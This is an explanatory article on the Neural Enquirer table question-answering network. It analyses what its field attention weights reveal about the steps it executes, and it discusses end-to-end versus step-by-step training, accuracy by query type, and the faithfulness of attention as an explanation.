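# What Attention Weights Reveal About the Operations of Neural Table Executors

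## What does a neural table executor compute, and where do its attention weights sit?

Table question answering means answering a question in ordinary language from the contents of a table. In the traditional approach, semantic parsing, a parser translates the question into a logical form, a small program much like a database command, and an interpreter runs it on the table. In the mid-2010s, researchers began training single neural networks to do both jobs without writing out a program. *Neural Enquirer* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the earliest, a network of the same name that passes a table through a chain of learned steps called executors.

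At every step but the last, the executor spreads a set of weights over the table's columns. The weights are easy to plot, and on some queries the plots resemble the program a semantic parser would produce, with the weight on the column needed for a filter at one step and on the column needed for a maximum at the next. Yin and colleagues took the plots as a record of the query being executed. How far that reading holds depends on what an executor computes and where the weights enter the computation. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* that large language models have since become the dominant way of processing tables. But Neural Enquirer is small enough to write out in full, and its designers knew the correct steps for every query they tested it on.

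### One question, one program, one answer

*Neural Enquirer* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2016), a shorter workshop version of the paper, introduces the network with a table of made-up figures for four Olympic Games.

| `host_city` | `year` | `#_medals` | `#_duration` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Athens | 2004 | 1,500 | 35 |
| Beijing | 2008 | 2,500 | 30 |
| London | 2012 | 2,300 | 40 |

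The question is "Which city hosted the longest Olympic Games before the Games in Beijing?" In a notation close to SQL, the standard language for querying databases, its logical form is

`where year < (select year, where host_city = Beijing), argmax(host_city, #_duration)`

`argmax(A, B)` returns the value in column A from the row with the largest value in column B. A person running the program by hand would find the Beijing row, take its year (2008), and keep the rows with an earlier year (Sydney and Athens). They would then find the longest duration among those rows (35 days) and return the city in that row, Athens. Without the year condition, the answer would be London, which has the longest Games in the table.

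A named column such as `host_city` is a field. Each of the five steps applies an operator, such as filter, compare or find the maximum, to a field, which is the step's operand. The full correct sequence of operators and operands is the execution trace. A query's denotation is its answer on a given table, which here is Athens.

Neural Enquirer can learn from queries, tables and denotations alone. This saves a great deal of expert labour because nobody has to supply the logical form, but it raises a problem already known in semantic parsing. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) calls a logical form spurious if it reaches the right denotation for the wrong reasons. In its example, a question asks where an athlete's last first-place finish occurred, and a program that picks the row with the largest finishing time happens to return the right country. The Olympic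 table has such accidents too. Athens has the fewest medals and is also in the row just above Beijing. Training on the answer "Athens" alone gives equal credit to any of these procedures on this table, and only other tables can separate them. If Athens's medal count were raised to 2,400, for example, the fewest-medals rule would return Sydney. A semantic parser's program can at least be printed and recognised as spurious, but a fully neural executor produces no program to inspect, which is a large part of the appeal of its attention weights.

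### Embeddings and attention

Neural networks compute on numbers, so the network first turns each word into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that stands for the word. These numbers usually start out random, and training adjusts them.

Attention is a way of combining several vectors into one. The network gives each vector a score, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds up the vectors in those proportions. The conversion is the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. For vectors $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_N$ with scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$,

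$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_k)}, \qquad \mathbf{c} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{h}_j .$$

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used this device in a network that translated English into French. The network computed a new set of weights over the English words for each French word. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted these weights as a grid of grey squares and called the plot an "intuitive way to inspect" how the two sentences lined up. In one grid, the strong weights ran in reverse order where French reverses the English word order. Yin and colleagues cite this work as related to their own mechanism and adopted its practice of plotting the weights.

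### The two encoders

Neural Enquirer begins with two independent encoders. The query encoder takes only the question as input and reads it in both directions with a gated recurrent unit, a network that takes in one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It then joins the two final summaries end to end into a single vector $\mathbf{q}$, the query embedding.

The table encoder, for its part, never receives the question. For the cell in row $m$ and column $n$ it takes the embedding $\mathbf{L}[w_{mn}]$ of the cell's value and the embedding $\mathbf{f}_n$ of the field name, and fuses them into one cell embedding:

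$$\mathbf{e}_{mn} = \tanh\left(\mathbf{W}\,[\mathbf{L}[w_{mn}];\,\mathbf{f}_n] + \mathbf{b}\right).$$

The semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ are learned during training. The same number therefore has different embeddings in the `#_duration` and `#_medals` columns. A table with $M$ rows and $N$ columns becomes an $M \times N$ grid of these embeddings, and every executor works from this grid.

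### Inside an executor

An executor has two parts, a Reader and an Annotator. The attention weights belong to the Reader.

For each row $m$, the Reader of executor number $\ell$ forms a read vector, the weighted sum of the row's cell embeddings:

$$\mathbf{r}_m^{\ell} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \tilde\omega^{\ell}(\mathbf{f}_n)\,\mathbf{e}_{mn}, \qquad \tilde\omega^{\ell}(\mathbf{f}_n) = \frac{\exp\left(s_n^{\ell}\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\left(s_k^{\ell}\right)}, \qquad s_n^{\ell} = \mathrm{DNN}_1^{(\ell)}\left(\mathbf{q},\,\mathbf{g}^{\ell-1},\,\mathbf{f}_n\right).$$

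A small feed-forward network, $\mathrm{DNN}_1^{(\ell)}$, computes the score $s_n^{\ell}$ of each field. The weights $\tilde\omega^{\ell}$ are the field attention of that executor. An attention map shows the field attention at every step for one query.

The score depends on the name of the field, the query embedding, and $\mathbf{g}^{\ell-1}$, the previous executor's summary of the whole table. It does not take the row's cells as input, so all rows share one set of weights, which Yin and colleagues call "agnostic to the values of entries". Suppose an executor places 0.9 on `host_city`, 0.06 on `year` and 0.02 on each of the other two fields. The read vector for the Beijing row is then mostly the embedding of Beijing with a little of 2008 mixed in, and the read vector for the London row is mostly London with a little of 2012, in the same proportions. The weights select columns and cannot favour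 one row over another. Cell values can influence the weights only through the table summary $\mathbf{g}^{\ell-1}$. Executor-1 has no earlier executor to supply a summary, so its field attention can depend only on the question and the field names.

In *Coupling Distributed and Symbolic Execution for Natural Language Queries*, Mou, Lu and colleagues (2016) built a network with the same overall design and gave its field attention the same three inputs. They point out that shuffling the columns doesn't change the result, because the score uses a field's name, not its position.

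The Annotator then computes a row annotation, the vector in which the executor stores its result for row $m$:

$$\mathbf{a}_m^{\ell} = \mathrm{DNN}_2^{(\ell)}\left([\mathbf{r}_m^{\ell};\,\mathbf{q};\,\mathbf{a}_m^{\ell-1};\,\mathbf{g}^{\ell-1}]\right).$$

The network that annotates each row takes as input the read vector $\mathbf{r}_m^{\ell}$, the query embedding, the same row's annotation from the previous executor, and the previous table summary. Field attention affects it only through the read vector. Any filtering or comparing within a row must happen in this network, which has three layers and outputs a vector of 20 numbers with no assigned meanings. Mou and colleagues tried adding an explicit gate to indicate which rows an executor had selected, hoping to make the result easier to interpret, but the gates were also hard to interpret, and accuracy fell.

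Once every row has its annotation, the executor pools them into the table annotation $\mathbf{g}^{\ell}$. It takes the largest value found in each position:

$$g_k^{\ell} = \max_{1 \le m \le M} a_{m,k}^{\ell}.$$

Here $a_{m,k}^{\ell}$ is the $k$-th number in the annotation of row $m$. If three rows had the two-number annotations (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3), the table annotation would be (0.7, 0.9), which matches no single row. Yin and colleagues tried other kinds of pooling and found this one worked best. They assume that row annotations are enough for operations on one row at a time, such as checking whether the city is Beijing, and that table annotations can be used for superlatives, which need the whole table.

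Under the equations, one row's annotation never enters another row's computation directly, so row 1 can affect the treatment of row 2 only through the table annotation. Take the Beijing question, and suppose the executors divide the work as the logical form suggests. Executor-1 attends to `host_city`, and the Annotator marks the row whose city matches the question. Executor-2 attends to `year`, and the marked row's annotation carries 2008 into the table annotation. Executor-3 attends to `year` again, and the Annotator compares each row's year with the 2008 from the table annotation. Executor-4 attends to `#_duration`, and pooling extracts the largest value among the remaining rows. The row annotations do not yet show which row holds that maximum, because the Annotator ran before pooling produced it, so the next executor has to match each row against it. Even in this ideal case, finding the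 row with the maximum takes parts of two executors.

Yin and colleagues present this division of labour beside their diagram of the network, as the operation each executor "is supposed to perform". The equations do not enforce it. Each executor has its own trained networks, but Yin and colleagues add in a footnote that the same executor may perform different operations for different queries.

### The last executor

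Executor-5 has no Reader and no field attention. A third network, $f_{\mathrm{ANS}}$, scores every cell of the table as a candidate answer, and a softmax over all the cells turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w_{mn} \mid Q, T) = \frac{\exp\left(f_{\mathrm{ANS}}(\mathbf{e}_{mn}, \mathbf{q}, \mathbf{a}_m^{\ell-1}, \mathbf{g}^{\ell-1})\right)}{\sum_{m'=1}^{M}\sum_{n'=1}^{N}\exp\left(f_{\mathrm{ANS}}(\mathbf{e}_{m'n'}, \mathbf{q}, \mathbf{a}_{m'}^{\ell-1}, \mathbf{g}^{\ell-1})\right)} .$$

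For each cell, the fifth executor takes as input the cell's own embedding, the query embedding, and the row and table annotations from Executor-4. Unlike in the Reader, the value of the individual cell matters here. An attention map of Neural Enquirer therefore shows weights over fields for the first four executors and answer probabilities over cells for the fifth. The answer is always a single cell, so the network can return a city or a duration from the table but not a sum or an average. Yin and colleagues note in the workshop version that the last executor, although devoted to returning answers, could still carry out part of the execution inside its own three-layer network.

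For a table with ten fields, four executors produce forty attention weights per query, ten each. If the table also has ten rows, they store a total of 880 numbers in their row and table annotations.

### Training

In end-to-end training the network adjusts all its parts at once, embeddings included, to raise the probability it assigns to the correct answer $y^{(i)}$ for each training query $Q^{(i)}$ and table $T^{(i)}$:

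$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{N2N}} = \sum_{i} \log p\left(y^{(i)} \mid Q^{(i)}, T^{(i)}\right).$$

The objective makes no mention of the field attention. Any pattern of weights that helps produce right answers is as good as any other.

Step-by-step training adds a reward for attending to the correct field. If $\mathbf{f}^{\star}_{i,\ell}$ is the field that executor $\ell$ ought to use for query $i$, the objective becomes

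$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SbS}} = \sum_{i}\left[\log p\left(y^{(i)} \mid Q^{(i)}, T^{(i)}\right) + \alpha \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\log \tilde\omega^{\ell}(\mathbf{f}^{\star}_{i,\ell})\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of executors and Yin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. The inner sum leaves out the last executor, which has no field attention to reward. For the Beijing question the extra term pushes the weight of `host_city` in Executor-1 towards 1. Yin and colleagues say that this can force the executor to learn to find the Beijing row. What the term specifies, though, is a field for each step and never an operation. The pressure to do the right thing with `host_city` still comes from the final answer alone.

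### The synthetic Olympic task

Yin and colleagues tested the network on data they generated themselves. Each table has ten rows and ten fields: the four in the example above, plus the number of participants, the audience size, and the host country with its GDP, area and population. A program fills the cells at random from a vocabulary of 120 place names and 120 numbers. It then generates a question from one of four types of template and computes the correct answer.

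| Query type | Example | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Select_Where | How many people participated in the game in Beijing? | `select #_participants, where host_city = Beijing` |
| Superlative | How big is the country which hosted the shortest game? | `argmin(country_size, #_duration)` |
| Where_Superlative | How many medals are in the first game after 2008? | `where year > 2008, argmin(#_medals, year)` |
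| Nest | Which country hosted the longest game before the game in Athens? | `where year < (select year, where host_city = Athens), argmax(host_country, #_duration)` |

A Nest query contains a smaller query and, like the Beijing question, needs all five steps. The simpler types need fewer steps, so they don't require every executor. The training sets held 25,000 or 100,000 examples, with Nest queries twice as common as each of the other types. The test set held 5,000 queries of each type and shared no tables or queries with the training data.

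Matching words to fields is not trivial, because questions can refer to the same field in different ways, such as "How big is the country" and "What is the size of the country". The same pattern can also refer to different fields, as when "in China" refers to the host country and "in Beijing" to the host city. A phrase like "after the game in Beijing" requires comparing years. Still, these are template questions about small random tables, and Yin and colleagues left questions with a large real-world vocabulary to future work. This artificiality is mostly an advantage for studying attention maps, because every query comes with its logical form, so an observer can compare the field attention at each step with the field that the correct program would use.

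### Operand, operator, and two standards for an explanation

Yin and colleagues based their interpretation on that comparison. They trained the network end to end, plotted the weights for a query for the Games with the most medals among those with fewer than a certain number of participants, and set the plot beside the logical form. "We can guess confidently", they wrote, that one executor performed the filter and the next found the maximum. In the workshop version, they used "deduce" instead of "guess" and also stated that the logical forms are only for reference and unknown to the network. Their interpretation, stated generally, is that the field attended to at a step shows the operation performed there.

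The claim has two parts that need separate evidence. The first is that the step worked on the field with the most weight (the operand). The second is what the step did with that field (the operator). In the ideal execution of the Beijing question, Executor-2 retrieves a year and Executor-3 compares years, but both place all their weight on `year`, so their panels in the attention map would be identical. Someone who knows the logical form can tell which step does which, but the attention weights don't show it.

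Cho, Amplayo and colleagues (2018) objected in *Adversarial TableQA* that Neural Enquirer condenses each step into a single column vector, which makes it hard to know what condition and operation the step has selected. Their own network chooses a column, then a comparison such as "greater", then a value to compare with, and exposes each choice. Mou and colleagues observed that Neural Enquirer's field attention generally matches its selection of columns, but still judged that the network "lacks explicit interpretation". Their method couples a similar network with a second system that predicts an operator and a field separately at every step. The second system initially learns to choose fields from the network's attention. Neural Programmer, from the same year as Neural Enquirer, also chooses from a list of operations that its designers wrote in advance.

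An attention map used to explain how a network reached its answer can be judged by two standards, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions that most later work follows. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. It can be either one without the other. The paper's example is a system with a separate component that writes justifications for the model's decisions and is trained on justifications written by humans. Its justifications will sound right whether or not they reflect how the model decided. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps both standards and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal.

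Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines apply to table executors. They warn against trusting a model because its designers call it inherently interpretable, and cite attention as a mechanism that had been trusted in this way. They also hold that tests of faithfulness should not use correct answers supplied by people, since those reflect what the model ought to do. By that rule, a match between an attention map and the logical form makes the map plausible. The match is some reason to suspect that the network follows the same steps, because chance alone would seldom pick the right field out of ten at several steps in a row. But it does not show that the answer depended on those fields in the way the logical form specifies. Showing that requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal value to see whether the output changes.

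Jacovi and Goldberg expect faithfulness to come in degrees, and measuring the degree is a separate problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several common measures. One deletes the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and records how far the model's confidence drops. Another keeps only those parts and checks that the model stays confident. The two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts partly to differences over what an explanation claims about the model, and an attention map can also be interpreted as different claims. If it is taken as a claim about operands, that certain fields mattered at a certain step, then deleting or isolating those fields would be a reasonable test. That test would not be enough for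 a claim about operators, such as that a step filtered or found a maximum, because a network could pass the deletion test on every field while doing something else with the values.

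## What do the attention maps show for simple and nested queries?

Yin and colleagues plotted attention maps for a handful of queries. Four of them, Q5, Q7, Q8 and Q9, are English questions about the Olympic tables. The network answered them after end-to-end training.

Q5 asks how long the Games with the most medals lasted, among Games with fewer than 3,000 participants. Q7 asks which country hosted the longest Games before the Games in Athens, and Q8 asks how many people watched the earliest Games that lasted longer than the Games of 1956. Both are Nest queries. The network answered Q7 correctly and Q8 incorrectly. Q9 contains a city name that does not occur in the training data.

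Comparing an attention map with a logical form requires first deciding which executor should perform each step. The nested queries have five steps, one for each executor. Q5 has only three, and since Executor-5 must return the answer, any two of the other four could perform the filter and the maximum. The table places these steps in Executors 3 and 4, where Yin and colleagues found them.

| Executor | Q5 | Q7 | Q8 |
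|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no step needed | `host_city`: find Athens | `year`: find 1956 |
| 2 | no step needed | `year`: retrieve it | `#_duration`: retrieve it |
| 3 | `#_participants`: keep rows below 3,000 | `year`: keep earlier rows | `#_duration`: keep longer Games |
| 4 | `#_medals`: find the maximum | `#_duration`: find the maximum | `year`: find the minimum |
| 5 | `#_duration`: return it | `host_country`: return it | `#_audience`: return it |

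### A filter followed by a superlative

In the map for Q5, Executor-3 attends to `#_participants` and Executor-4 to `#_medals`. Executor-5 gives a high probability to the `#_duration` cell in the third row, which is the correct answer. The filter-then-maximum interpretation is based on this map. In the workshop version, Yin and colleagues concluded that each executor "actually learns its execution logic from just the correct answers".

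The weights of Executors 1 and 2, by contrast, "appear to be meaningless". Yin and colleagues explain that Q5 needs only three steps and that the network learned to leave them to the last three executors. The architecture gives some reason to expect this, because every executor recomputes the row annotations. The result of a filter performed by Executor-1 would have to be preserved through three recomputations before it reached Executor-5, compared with one for a filter performed by Executor-3.

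Still, "meaningless" describes only how the weights look when compared with a logical form. Executors 1 and 2 computed annotations for Q5, and Executor-3 took them as input. If the early weights spread over many fields, the annotations could hold a little information about each field, but the map does not show whether the later executors used it.

The workshop version describes Executor-4 as finding the row with the most medals. An earlier draft of the paper, which used queries in an SQL-like notation instead of English, contains the map of a similar query. In that draft, Yin and colleagues wrote that Executor-4 finds the maximum value and the last executor chooses the row that holds it. The earlier wording fits the equations better, because annotation comes before pooling. Executor-4 could mark the row with the most medals only if an earlier executor had already put medal counts into the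 table annotation. Executor-3 was attending to participants, so only Executors 1 and 2 could have done this, and the workshop version's account sets their weights aside.

The map in the earlier draft strengthens the case in one respect. Its query filters on `country_size`, finds the longest Games and returns the audience. Executor-3 attends to `country_size` and Executor-4 to `#_duration`, while the attention of the first two executors again looks meaningless. Meaningful attention therefore appeared late in two separately trained networks, on different queries in different notations.

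### A nested query answered correctly

Q7 needs all five executors. Yin and colleagues report that the last three work much as they do for Q5, with Executor-3 focusing on `year`, Executor-4 focusing on `#_duration`, and Executor-5 returning the country. Executors 1 and 2 should find the Athens row and retrieve its year, but Yin and colleagues call their logic "a bit obscure" because the weights are spread across the fields instead of centring on `host_city` and then `year`.

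The answer is still right, possibly by luck. If the longest Games in the whole table came before Athens, a network that ignored the year condition would still name the right country. Mou and colleagues estimate that a program that gets the nested step wrong has about an even chance of answering correctly on this dataset.

The network may instead have run the sub-query with attention weights that do not make it obvious. Suppose Executor-1 divides its weight between `host_city` and `year`. The read vector for the Athens row then contains both the name and the year. A single Annotator could match the name against the question and write the year into that row's annotation, and pooling could carry the year into the table annotation. The sub-query would then take only one executor, and neither field would have a weight near 1.

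Yin and colleagues accept this kind of explanation elsewhere. They also built a variant of the network that works on two tables at once, with one executor per table at each step. One table lists the Games and the other lists countries, and the `country` field links them. In their map for one correctly answered query, the first executor on the Games table attends to both `country` and `year`, although the query never mentions the linking field. They interpret this mixture as purposeful, because the row annotations then contain both the year the query asks about and the country needed to look up the second table.

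Weight on two fields at once is interpreted as a sensible combination in the two-table query, while scattered weight in Q7 is interpreted as a sign of incomplete learning. Both interpretations may be correct, but the weights alone don't show whether a mixture is useful.

### A nested query answered wrongly

Q8 has the same five-step structure as Q7, with the year 1956 in place of Athens. Yin and colleagues report that the weights of the first two executors are again disordered and that Executor-5 picks a wrong cell.

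The network may have returned the wrong audience for Q8 because it failed to find the duration of the 1956 Games and so filtered on the wrong threshold. The attention map alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because the map for Q7 shows the same sign of failure, yet the network answered Q7 correctly. Without the answers, the first two panels of each map give a reader no good ground for predicting which query the network got wrong. Stronger support would come from finding the wrong threshold in the annotations, or from showing that supplying the right one corrects the answer.

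The logical form printed with Q8 also mistakenly uses a "less than" sign, although the question asks for Games that lasted more days. This error does not affect the comparison, because field attention does not show the operator. A network that kept the shorter Games and one that kept the longer Games could have identical maps for this query.

### Accuracy by query type

The three maps quite closely follow the accuracies that Yin and colleagues report for the smaller and larger training sets.

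| Query type | End-to-end, 25,000 | End-to-end, 100,000 | Step-by-step, 25,000 | Step-by-step, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select_Where | 96.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Superlative | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Where_Superlative | 80.4% | 98.5% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Nest | 60.5% | 64.7% | 92.1% | 99.7% |
| All types | 84.0% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 99.9% |

The baseline, a conventional semantic parser called SEMPRE, reached 65.2% overall on the smaller training set and 34.4% on Nest queries, so the network's results were good for their time. Mou and colleagues quote the same end-to-end figures for the smaller set from the conference version of the paper, and the English versions appear to agree on the results.

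With end-to-end training, quadrupling the data made accuracy nearly perfect on Where_Superlative queries, which include Q5, but raised it by only about four points on Nest queries. Nest queries then accounted for about 94% of the errors, though they made up a quarter of the test set.

The earlier draft helps to rule out two explanations for the plateau, one of which is difficulty with English. In the SQL-like notation, a query lists its field names in the order of execution (`host_city`, then `year`, then `year` again), so there is no phrasing to interpret. Yin and colleagues still got only 68.0% on Nest queries with end-to-end training, and the first two executors were just as obscure in the map of a correctly answered query.

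The simpler queries, which don't need Executors 1 and 2, don't seem to cause the plateau by limiting what those executors learn from nested ones. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on one query type each. A five-executor network trained only on Nest queries scored 38.8% with 5,000 examples, 62.7% with 20,000 and 65.0% with 50,000. Training on the mixture did slightly better, so the simpler queries may have helped.

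### The vanishing-gradient conjecture

Yin and colleagues suggest that the obscure weights result from the training signal decaying over the long path from the answer back to the first two executors, a problem known as vanishing gradients.

Training adjusts each number in a network according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that number would change the objective. For an early executor, the gradient has to pass back through every later one. Along the path that runs through a single row's annotations, the signal that reaches Executor-1 is a product:

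$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \mathbf{a}_m^{4}}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathbf{a}_m^{4}}{\partial \mathbf{a}_m^{3}}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathbf{a}_m^{3}}{\partial \mathbf{a}_m^{2}}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathbf{a}_m^{2}}{\partial \mathbf{a}_m^{1}} .$$

Each of the last three factors passes through a three-layer network. If each factor cut the signal to a fifth, Executor-1 would receive less than a hundredth of what Executor-4 receives. Pooling reduces the signal further, because the gradient for each number in a table annotation goes back only to the row that supplied it.

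The conjecture fits the broad pattern, in which the executors nearest the answer have readable weights, those farther away do not, and more data of the same kind brings little improvement. But the papers report no measurement of the gradients, and another explanation predicts much the same pattern. Correct answers may provide too little information about the early steps. If ignoring the sub-query gives the right answer about half the time, a network can earn a good deal of reward without learning to handle the sub-query. It must then learn a five-step procedure starting from a three-step one that already works fairly well.

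An experiment by Mou and colleagues gives this alternative some support. Their symbolic executor chooses an operator and a field at each step, and during training the reward for a correct answer goes directly to every choice, without passing back through the later steps. When trained on answers alone, it also learned only the last one or two steps of complicated queries. Vanishing gradients through a stack of executors cannot explain that failure, but they may still contribute to Neural Enquirer's, since the two systems could fail at the same place for different reasons.

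### What step-by-step training changes

Step-by-step training supplies the correct fields. For Q7, with $\alpha = 0.2$, the training objective would be

$$\log p(y \mid Q, T) + 0.2\left[\log\tilde\omega^{1}(\mathbf{f}_{\text{city}}) + \log\tilde\omega^{2}(\mathbf{f}_{\text{year}}) + \log\tilde\omega^{3}(\mathbf{f}_{\text{year}}) + \log\tilde\omega^{4}(\mathbf{f}_{\text{duration}})\right].$$

The bracket reaches its maximum of 0 when all four weights equal 1. If every executor spread its attention evenly over the ten fields, each weight would be 0.1 and the added term would be about −1.84. The network can remove that penalty only by moving its attention to the listed fields.

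The added term raised accuracy on nested queries from 60.5% to 92.1% with 25,000 examples and from 64.7% to 99.7% with 100,000. The architecture can therefore answer these queries, and the limitation lay in end-to-end training. The improvement doesn't show whether vanishing gradients were the cause. The added term would fix them by giving each early executor its own signal, but it also supplies information that the answer lacks, which could explain the improvement instead.

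The map for Q7 also changed. Yin and colleagues report that the weights now fall entirely on the relevant field at each step, with a value of 1.0. In the earlier draft, they made the same comparison for a nested query in SQL-like notation. The weights of Executors 1 and 2 differed between the two kinds of training, while those of Executors 3 and 4 were exactly the same. Yin and colleagues took this to suggest that the network had learned a "different execution logic" from step-by-step training. If so, the end-to-end network had answered the same query correctly without following the procedure in the logical form, at least in its first two steps.

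Mou and colleagues saw a similar change in their version of the network. In the example they plot, end-to-end training gave readable weights at the last three steps but incorrect, scattered ones at the early step. After they trained the network on the steps found by their symbolic executor, its field attention became nearly perfect.

The step-by-step map matches the program best, but it is weaker evidence that the executors follow the program than the untidy end-to-end map is. Under step-by-step training, a match is likely whether or not the executors follow the program, because the objective rewards the attention weight itself, regardless of what the Annotator does with the read vector.

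In Q7, an executor could put a weight of 1.0 on a column it doesn't need to read. Executors 2 and 3 both attend to `year`. Executor-2 could store each row's year in its row annotation and pass the Athens year to the table annotation. Executor-3 would then have everything it needs for the comparison without reading `year` again. Training would still push its weight on `year` to 1.0, so the map would look the same whether or not Executor-3 used what it read.

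With end-to-end training, no such reward exists. In Q5, Executor-3 focuses on `#_participants` and Executor-4 on `#_medals`, most likely because reading those fields helped produce right answers at some point in training. The match is also fairly unlikely to be pure chance. If each of the four executors picked one of ten fields at random, `#_participants` would be followed at some later step by `#_medals` only about 5% of the time. (The figure would be 1% if the two executors had been specified in advance.) But random choice is a weak baseline, because the question mentions participants and medals, and field attention takes the question as input. A network that merely attended to whatever the question mentions would produce such matches much more often.

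The identical late weights in the earlier draft's comparison are perhaps the best evidence of this kind. The end-to-end network selected on its own the same fields that the labels would later specify. This supports a claim about operands, but only for two executors on one query.

### A city the network had never seen

In Q9 the attention departs from the logical form in a way that makes sense. This query comes from an experiment on words that do not occur in training. Yin and colleagues divided the vocabulary into entity words (the names of cities and countries) and operation words, which include the numbers. They trained the operation words' embeddings as usual but gave each entity word a fixed random embedding. A random vector is enough for lookup because a name has the same vector in the question and in the table. A new city can therefore receive its own random vector and work much like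 a familiar one.

In the earlier draft, a separate network was trained for each query type on 20,000 examples and tested on queries whose city and country names were all new. Accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 93.7% on Where_Superlative queries and by less than a percentage point on the other types, with Nest queries almost unchanged at 62.6%.

In English queries, a phrase with "in" can name either a city or a country, an ambiguity that the SQL-like notation avoids. The network can learn which familiar names are cities, but the phrase gives no clue when the name is new. In the map for Q9, the network attends first to `host_city` and then to `host_country`, as though checking both columns for the name.

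The logical form has a single condition, on `host_city`, so a simple count of matches would record the second lookup as a mistake. Yet the lookup is a sensible way to handle an unknown name, and the logical form gives little reason to expect it. Q9 is therefore more informative about the network than the perfect map for Q7, where the attention exactly followed the pattern learned in training.

This interpretation needs the same caution as the others, because "checking" a field means comparing its cells with the name in the question, and the weights show only that the executor read the cells. The second lookup is also odd. The table annotation could have shown the next executor that the name had already been found among the cities, so the field attention could have moved on. It went to `host_country` anyway, which suggests a fixed routine for unfamiliar names, but the weights would look the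 same if the first check had failed to record its result.

### How the queries were chosen

For the workshop version, Yin and colleagues sampled two test queries that the network had answered correctly, labelled Q5 and Q7 in the longer paper. They left out Q8, which the network got wrong, and Q9, which contains an unseen city. Using only correct answers is reasonable for illustrating how a network can succeed, but it probably favours maps that resemble the logical form, since a network that reads the wrong fields will more often be wrong.

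The sample is also very small. The network trained end to end on 100,000 examples answered about 3,200 of the 5,000 nested test queries correctly and about 1,800 incorrectly. The maps for the English questions show one correct answer and one incorrect answer. Yin and colleagues had the correct field for every step of every query, because step-by-step training requires it, so they could have counted how often the field with the most weight was the right one, but they published no such count. They also did not report an intervention, such as raising the participant number of the winning row in Q5 above 3,000 to see whether the answer moved to another row.

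None of this was unusual for a paper whose main subject was a new architecture, and in the abstract of the conference version Yin and colleagues modestly call the experiments a "proof-of-concept" on "small-scale" tables. But it limits what can be learned from Q7 and Q8 about the obscure early steps. If scattered weights meant that the network had failed to run the sub-query, they should be more common among the 1,800 wrong answers than among the 3,200 right ones. Q7 and Q8 provide one map from each group, both scattered, which is too few to make that comparison.

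## What can a field's weight reveal by design, and what does it leave out?

The published maps cover only a handful of queries, but the executor's equations hold for every network with the same design, however it was trained. We can therefore draw some conclusions about field attention from the equations, without experiments. The firmest are about fields that receive almost no weight.

### What a weight near zero rules out

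In the first four executors, cell values enter the computation only through the read vector, which multiplies each cell's embedding by the weight of its field. A field with zero weight at a step adds nothing to any row's read vector at that step. If its weight is zero at all four steps, its values don't affect the annotations that reach Executor-5.

Such a column can still affect the answer in one way, because Executor-5 reads every cell directly as a candidate. Write $S_{mn}$ for the score that $f_{\mathrm{ANS}}$ gives the cell in row $m$ and column $n$. The odds between two candidates depend only on their own scores:

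$$\frac{p(w_{ij})}{p(w_{kl})} = \exp\left(S_{ij} - S_{kl}\right).$$

Each score depends on the candidate's own embedding, the query and the annotations. Changing the values in the zero-weight column therefore changes only the scores of that column's cells. One of those cells could become or stop being the answer, but the odds between any two cells elsewhere in the table stay the same.

This lets an attention map rule out some spurious procedures. One is the fewest-medals rule for the Beijing question, under which raising Athens's count to 2,400 changes the answer from Athens to Sydney. If `#_medals` has zero weight at all four steps, the new count cannot alter the odds between Athens and Sydney, so the network isn't following that rule. No map is needed to rule out a procedure based on the table's other accident, that Athens is in the row just above Beijing. Mou and colleagues point out that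 reordering the rows makes no difference to their version of the network. The same is true of Neural Enquirer, because every row goes through the same networks and pooling doesn't depend on their order.

A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so in practice we need to bound the effect of a small weight. The tanh function in the table encoder keeps every number in a cell embedding between −1 and 1. Changing one cell therefore moves each number in that row's read vector by less than twice the field's weight. For a weight of 0.001, the change is less than 0.002. Later layers could magnify such a small change, but only with very large parameters.

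The argument also depends on what the weights apply to. In many text networks, they apply to internal vectors that already mix several words. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) notes that attention over the hidden states of a recurrent network does not faithfully attribute a decision to single words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) reports only a weak relationship between each input and the internal vector at the same position, on three text classification tasks. Neural Enquirer avoids this problem at the level of cells. Its table encoder builds each cell embedding from one value and one field name, so weight on `year` applies to the years and nothing else in the row.

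A high weight supports a weaker conclusion than a low one. It makes a field's values available to the Annotator, which may ignore them. The step-by-step map for Q7, with weights of 1.0 on `host_city`, `year` and `#_duration`, illustrates the difference. Those rewarded weights are weak evidence of how the executors used the three fields. They are much better evidence about the rest of the table, because weights limit what passes into the read vector however they came about. Six fields, including `#_medals` and `population`, can have had little or no influence on the choice of row, and `host_country` could matter only as the answer. (A figure of 1.0 rounded to one decimal place would still leave up to 0.05 for other fields.)

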